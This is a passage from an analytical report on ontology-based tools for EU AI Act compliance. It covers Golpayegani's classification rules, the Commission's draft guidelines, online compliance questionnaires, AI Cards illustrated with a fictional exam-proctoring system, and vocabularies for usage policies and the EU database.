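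Golpayegani's rules do not include the Article 6(3) exemption, so a "high-risk" result means the system matches a description in Annex III and is probably high-risk. The provider still has to consider whether the exemption applies and, if relying on it, document the assessment and register the system. Rules could encode part of this assessment, since the four conditions are kinds of purpose and VAIR already has a term for profiling. It would be much harder to reduce whether a remaining risk is "significant" to a list of values.

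### Products and prohibited practices

The five concepts are not enough for AI in products covered by Annex I. Such a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by a listed law, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess it. Golpayegani tried the approach on two of these laws. For toys, she needed the purpose (use in play), the AI subject (children under 14) and a sixth concept, *modality*, which records whether the AI is the product itself or a safety component. She also needed modality for medical devices. Even then, someone would have to work out separately whether the law requires an outside assessment. She did not analyse the other product laws, which call for specialist knowledge, and considers the result for Annex I inconclusive.

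Identifying prohibited practices requires eight concepts. The deployer is no longer relevant, but four concepts are new: the data the system processes, the place where it is used, the consequence and the impact. The place matters because the Act bans some uses only in certain settings, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The consequence and impact matter because three of the original eight prohibitions depend on harm, which nobody can determine from a description of the system's purpose.

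Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis develop this part further in *Semantic Patterns of Prohibited AI Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), where they separate out the severity of the harm and the people who suffer it. They give the example of a chatbot that poses as a friend to trick someone into sending money. Its recorded purpose is human-like conversation, but the rule identifies it as prohibited from its use of deception, the victim's impaired decision and the resulting financial loss. The Act allows for distorted behaviour to be an objective, but the researchers treat it as a consequence because providers hardly ever declare such an objective.

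A rule of this kind has to assign specific values to terms that the law leaves open to interpretation. The Act bans manipulation that causes "significant harm", while the printed rule requires harm of "extremely high" severity. If a provider rated the chatbot's harm as "high", the rule would miss it. The researchers accept that lawyers and policymakers need to check their interpretation.

The 2025 paper also expresses the rule in Notation3, a language for writing if-then rules, because the SHACL version had several layers of nested conditions and was hard to read. Although the paper does not mention it, the Notation3 version also avoids the problems with missing values and extra purposes, because it applies only if a matching value is present and ignores any others.

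A provider would need to check for prohibited practices first, as the web tool's page advises, because some systems fit both the prohibited and high-risk lists. The rules for the two lists are not yet integrated. The prohibition rules are also incomplete, since they cover only the eight original categories and the Digital Omnibus added more. The added prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

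### The Commission's guidelines

Article 6(5) of the Act required the European Commission to explain by 2 February 2026 how to classify systems as high-risk. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May and opened a consultation. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The draft is not binding but, according to the newsletter, is likely to influence how national authorities read Article 6.

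The guidelines explain the classification rules without changing them, as the consultancy The DPO Centre (2026) points out, so they should affect the descriptions people write more than the structure of Golpayegani's rules. According to *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, the draft covers intended purpose, human involvement, the Article 6(3) exemption, and complex systems, including AI agents. Agents are awkward for a method that starts from a stated purpose, because one agent can do many different jobs for the same deployer.

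The draft also contains practical examples, which could provide the independent test that the rules lack. People who had not worked on the rules could describe each example in VAIR's terms and compare the result with the Commission's answer. Any disagreement would mean that a rule or a description was wrong.

The Omnibus amended the Act itself. Postponing the high-risk duties does not affect the published rules, since none of them contains a date. But those rules follow the July 2024 text of the Act, so anyone relying on them now should compare them with the amended version.

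### Questionnaires and language models

Most people who want to classify a system use an online questionnaire. The most popular one had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026). The study examined 12 public tools, including one from the Commission but not Golpayegani's. The researchers tested the eight questionnaires among them on six invented cases, ranging from a CV-screening program to an email spam filter. The 48 resulting reports commonly included a risk level and a list of duties, but many did not establish the user's role under the Act, and the legal reasons were uneven. Tao and colleagues conclude that the tools are suitable only for early orientation and could give users a false sense of compliance.

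Golpayegani's method is better at giving legal reasons, at least when it finds a match, because the report cites a clause and anyone can inspect the rule behind it. A "not high-risk" result is less informative because it means only that no rule matched. The system may be harmless, the user may have chosen the wrong value, or the rule may be faulty.

Language models can work from an ordinary description, without a fixed list of values. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) demonstrates this with a model that can look up relevant text. The prompt gives the organisation's role, the domain, the type of system, its input data and its intended use, and asks for one of four risk levels. The model found 88% of the high-risk systems in the test, and 82% of the systems it labelled high-risk were high-risk. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines these two measures, it achieved 0.87 for prohibited systems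 and 0.85 for high-risk ones, but only 0.65 for limited risk and 0.45 for minimal risk. The paper says better results were expected for the first two because the Act describes them explicitly. It presents the test as a demonstration of its dataset, so the results give little indication of how well the best current models would do.

Golpayegani's rules have no comparable accuracy figure, so it is unknown whether they are more accurate than a language model. The rules always give the same answer for the same five values, and a wrong answer can be traced to a value or a condition. A language model can consider details that no list includes, but its errors may be harder to explain.

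Golpayegani and colleagues suggest combining language models with ontologies to classify large numbers of systems, with safeguards against invented information. A model could read the product's documents and propose values for the five concepts, a reviewer could correct them, and the SHACL rules could then classify the system. The reviewer would need to look for missing values as well as wrong ones, because the printed rule treats a missing value as a match.

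## Can the same data produce useful documentation?

Software can turn an AIRO description of a system into a one-page summary, a statement of permitted uses and a catalogue entry, but not into the full technical documentation that the Act requires. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) proposed the one-page summary, called an AI Card, because technical documentation is long, often confidential and hard for non-specialists to follow. A card gives customers, auditors and people affected by a system an overview of it without revealing sensitive details.

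Golpayegani designed the card with three researchers at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house research service, mostly during a six-week visit. She also discussed it with nine JRC experts in fields such as digital policy and cybersecurity, and revised the layout four times in response to their comments. The experts gave their own opinions, so the card has no official standing with the Commission.

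### The nine parts of a card

The researchers' main example is Proctify, the fictional exam monitor. A student takes an online exam in front of a webcam. The software works out the student's head position and gaze direction, and a model assesses whether they are behaving suspiciously, for instance by looking away from the screen or leaving the room. If so, it raises an alarm, and an instructor decides what to do. The students have agreed to the recording and know they must be alone.

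| Part of the card | What it covers | Proctify |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Version, form of the product, AI techniques, provider, developer | Version 1.0.2, software, deep learning, made by AIEduX |
| Intended use | The five concepts used for classification, and the place of use | A university uses it on students to detect prohibited behaviour in tests |
| Key components | Models, datasets and other parts, with links to their documentation; hardware | A facial analysis toolkit, a behaviour model and its dataset |
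| Data processing | What the system does with data, the legal basis and the source | Analyses webcam video with the students' consent |
| Human involvement | Level of automation, and the position of users and AI subjects | Partly automated; instructors respond to alarms |
| Risk profile | Likelihood, severity and remaining risk, and the types of control | Lower accuracy for some students; bias testing |
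| Quality | A chart of qualities such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | How often alarms are right, and how much prohibited behaviour they catch |
| Pre-determined changes | What will change, how often and why | Changes to the model |
| Compliance and certification | Laws, standards and codes of conduct | GDPR, ISO/IEC 42001 |

The part on human involvement covers people who are easily left out of technical documents. It records whether the provider intended users and AI subjects to be involved, whether they interact with the system and know about it, and how much control they have over its output. The options for control include opting out, challenging a result, correcting it and having it reversed afterwards. A flatmate who walks past the webcam, for example, is an unintended AI subject, which is why Proctify's data include "other occupant".

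A card also has a version number and an issue date, so that readers can compare old and new cards as the system changes.

### How queries fill in a card

Each card has a machine-readable version, a knowledge graph that uses the terms of AIRO and VAIR. Software extracts the card's contents from this graph with SPARQL queries. A SPARQL query is a pattern with gaps. The software looks for statements in the graph that fit the pattern and returns whatever fills the gaps. For example, the query for intended use looks for an AI system with a domain, a purpose, a capability, a deployer and an AI subject, and returns all five values.

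For Proctify, this query would return six rows, because the data contain three purposes and two kinds of AI subject, and SPARQL lists every combination. The program that draws the card has to merge these rows. The printed query also returns nothing if any of the five values is missing, so a provider that had not recorded a deployer would get an empty section instead of a section with one gap. Marking each value as optional in the query would solve this.

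Another type of query gives a yes-or-no answer. Golpayegani's example checks whether any logging measure addresses harm to the right to non-discrimination. An auditor could run it on hundreds of systems and then look more closely at those without such a measure. A "yes" would mean only that someone had recorded a measure, not that it worked.

Queries can also help with components from other companies. Annex IV requires details, such as how the training data was labelled, that a provider may not know if it bought its data or model. Many developers already publish information sheets called model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Golpayegani wrote a short program that finds a model in a system's description, follows the link to its model card and reads the licence. If suppliers published their documentation as knowledge graphs, a single query could combine it with the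 provider's own.

Golpayegani and colleagues write that the machine-readable version helps ensure that information is complete, correct and verifiable. It can help with completeness, since software can look for missing values, but it does much less for correctness. For example, the published data list Proctify's capability as facial recognition, although the system they describe analyses faces without identifying anyone. A card generated from the data would repeat the label, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the system falls under the Act's rules on biometric identification.

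### One risk, from the data to the card

Proctify may be less accurate for students with darker skin. A provider could record this risk with AIRO's relations, as in the statements below. The first and sixth are in the published data, and the others are illustrations based on the researchers' written description.

- *Proctify — has risk — lower accuracy for darker skin*
- *unrepresentative training data — is risk source for — lower accuracy for darker skin*
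- *lower accuracy for darker skin — has consequence — false alarms*
- *false alarms — has impact — harm to a student's career*
- *harm to a student's career — has impact on area — right to non-discrimination*
- *Proctify — has risk control — bias testing*
- *bias testing — detects — lower accuracy for darker skin*

Bias testing can reveal the problem but cannot correct it. The provider's other measures include making the dataset more representative, which addresses the source of the risk, and assigning expert human proctors, who might recognise a false alarm. But the provider has identified a risk that instructors will trust the alarms too much. If they do, the human check will give these students little protection.

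The visual card shows much less than this. Its risk profile summarises the likelihood, severity and remaining risk in four areas: health and safety, fundamental rights, society and the environment. It also shows whether the provider has applied technical, monitoring, cybersecurity, transparency or logging measures. A university would learn that Proctify poses some risk to fundamental rights and that the provider has done something about it, but not that the risk falls on students with darker skin, which an instructor ought to know before acting on an alarm.

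Proctify also raises more false alarms for students who wear glasses and makes more mistakes about students whose health condition or disability affects their facial behaviour. The provider would have to decide how to represent all these risks in one summary.

The researchers left out the details to keep the card short and protect confidential information. The machine-readable version can contain them, but a provider that wants to keep them confidential may not share that version.

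The impact assessment template from Nokia Bell Labs describes risks in detail but gives no quick overview. Golpayegani compared AI Cards with this template and four other formats on six criteria, and only AI Cards met all six. The criteria included a summarised view, a machine-readable version and alignment with the Act, which were her own design goals, so the result is weak evidence of which format a provider or customer would find most useful.

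### Why a card cannot replace the technical documentation

Under the amended Article 11, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), technical documentation must contain at least the elements listed in Annex IV and give authorities enough information to assess whether the system complies. Golpayegani took from Annex IV only what she needed for a risk-focused summary. The card leaves out the provider's internal processes, the details of its management systems and the documentation of its datasets and models.

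An assessor needs much of this missing information. For instance, a card can show that the remaining risk to fundamental rights is low, but not how the provider reached that conclusion, who accepted the risk or what the tests found. The provider must also monitor the system after release, and document both the plan for doing so and what was later done. Golpayegani says that AIRO and VAIR are insufficient for creating the technical documentation, partly because they do not cover such activities.

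It is also unclear exactly what a complete file would contain. Annex IV covers risk management in one line, which asks for a "detailed description" of the risk management system required by Article 9. Golpayegani and colleagues cite two earlier analyses of the documentation rules, which identified 20 and 50 pieces of information.

Smaller companies can provide the Annex IV information in a simplified way, and the Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized. Companies that choose this option must use a form the Commission will establish, so they cannot submit an AI Card instead. But assessment bodies must accept the form, and its fixed fields would suit Golpayegani's method well. Once the form exists, someone could write queries to fill in parts of it from the same data.

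### The survey

Golpayegani tested the card with an anonymous survey in 2024. The 50 respondents were 23 students on a data governance course at Dublin City University, 18 academics at the ADAPT Centre, and 9 people from industry, policy and standards. About 30% of the students also held notable positions in companies, public bodies or NGOs.

Most respondents (86%) considered the visual card useful or very useful for giving key information about a system and its risks. They most often suggested using it to communicate with people who have different levels of technical knowledge. However, four of the 23 students did not think it would be valuable for communicating with the public. Most respondents also considered the machine-readable version at least somewhat useful, especially for establishing a common language.

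In response to their comments, Golpayegani added the hardware, the source of the data, the legal basis for processing it and the system's ID in the EU database. Some students also asked for the system's limitations and a record of tests and bugs. The final card has no separate field for these, although a customer would probably want this information.

The survey measured usability with the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire of ten statements. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as "I think the AI Cards framework is easy to use", and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable. The formula is:

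*score = 2.5 × (20 + sum of odd-numbered answers − sum of even-numbered answers)*

Scores range from 0 to 100, and a person who answers 3 to everything gives a score of 50. AI Cards had a mean of 62.95 and a median of 61.25, which Golpayegani calls "fairly good" for a static document. The average usually given for the scale is 68, so AI Cards scored somewhat below average. The comparison is loose because the scale is meant for interactive products that people have used, and Golpayegani had to change some of the wording to suit a document.

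Golpayegani and colleagues reported after the first round that the students' mean was 66.30. The overall mean was 62.95, so the academics and professionals must have averaged about 60. The students' answers also suggest what users might find difficult. They mostly agreed that the card was easy to use, but their average rating was 3.35 for the statement that people would need technical support to use it and 3.30 for the statement that they would need to learn a lot first.

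These results probably make the card look better than it is. Four fifths of the respondents were students or Golpayegani's colleagues at the ADAPT Centre, and some had attended one of four introductory sessions. Because the survey was anonymous, she could not check whether the sessions had affected the answers.

More importantly, the respondents judged a finished example and did not have to fill in a card themselves. Nobody measured whether a card saved time or reduced mistakes in real compliance work. The survey is useful early evidence that people liked the idea and the layout, but not that the card makes compliance easier.

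Golpayegani replies that software is meant to generate the card, so she did not test how easily people could complete one. This is only a partial answer, since someone has to describe the system in AIRO's terms before any query can run. A provider that already keeps such a description can produce the card with little extra work, but for any other provider, creating the description is most of the work, and the survey did not cover it.

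She also points out that there were no real cases of compliance to study yet, and might be none for several years. That was fair in 2024, when the Act had only just become law. But she could still have run a trial with invented systems. For example, half of the participants could have used a card and half an ordinary report to answer the same questions about a system's risks.

### Stating permitted uses

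AIUP is a companion format for writing a provider's conditions of use as a policy that software can read. It extends the Open Digital Rights Language, the W3C's language for stating permissions, prohibitions and duties. In Golpayegani's example, AIEduX permits others to deploy Proctify if the domain is education, the purpose is detecting prohibited behaviour during tests and the AI subjects are students. In return, the deployer must train the people who use the system so that they do not rely on it too heavily.

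A university could state what it wants in the same format, and software could compare its request with the offer before the two sides sign an agreement. The agreement could later help an auditor decide who was responsible for misuse. AIUP cannot detect misuse, because that requires information about how the deployer actually uses the system.

A clear exclusion can also free a provider from a legal duty. If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the customer becomes the provider, and the original provider normally has to cooperate and share documentation. Under the amended Article 25, this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one. An AIUP policy could record that exclusion, although an ordinary contract could too.

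### Cataloguing systems for the EU database

AICat extends DCAT, the W3C's vocabulary for data catalogues, to cover AI systems and models. A catalogue entry for Proctify gives its name, provider, market status and the countries where it is available, and links to its model, its dataset and an AIUP policy stating the system's intended purpose. Golpayegani based the fields on the information the Act requires for registration in the EU database of high-risk systems. She left out anything that needs a longer description, such as an explanation of the system's logic.

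Providers must register Annex III systems before putting them on the market or into service, and public authorities must register their use of them. The European Commission's *Article 71* requires most of the information to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. Only the authorities can see the entries for certain sensitive areas, such as law enforcement and migration. Systems used in critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

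Providers that rely on the Article 6(3) exemption submit less information when they register. An earlier draft of the Omnibus would have removed their duty to register, according to *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*, by the law firm Travers Smith. Because the duty was kept, outsiders can see at least some of the systems that providers have judged not to be high-risk, and can question those judgements.

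AICat would help most with publishing and searching this information. If companies, public bodies and the Commission all used the same fields, a buyer could search their catalogues together. AICat would help less with registration. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a provider fills in an online form for each system and supplies its declaration of conformity and instructions for use. An AICat record would save little work unless the Commission let providers upload data.

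The Commission might also choose another vocabulary. Golpayegani considers MLDCAT-AP a candidate because the Commission's group on data interoperability supports it. It also extends DCAT and includes information about risks, which AICat currently lacks, but it would need new terms to describe whole AI systems. Golpayegani suggests combining it with AICat.

The database was not yet operating when the latest reports appeared in summer 2026. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* describes itself as the official database but is labelled "POC", which usually stands for "proof of concept". In July, the journalist Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission would not establish the database until the second half of 2027. *The View from Brussels # 27-2026* (2026), by the internet industry association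 eco, gives the third quarter of 2027 as the launch date.

It is also unclear when providers have to start registering. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to December 2027 but, as Henning points out, did not move the separate article on registration. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists that article as formally applicable since 2 August 2026 in its entry *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. If that is right, the duty to register began about a year before the database is due to launch.
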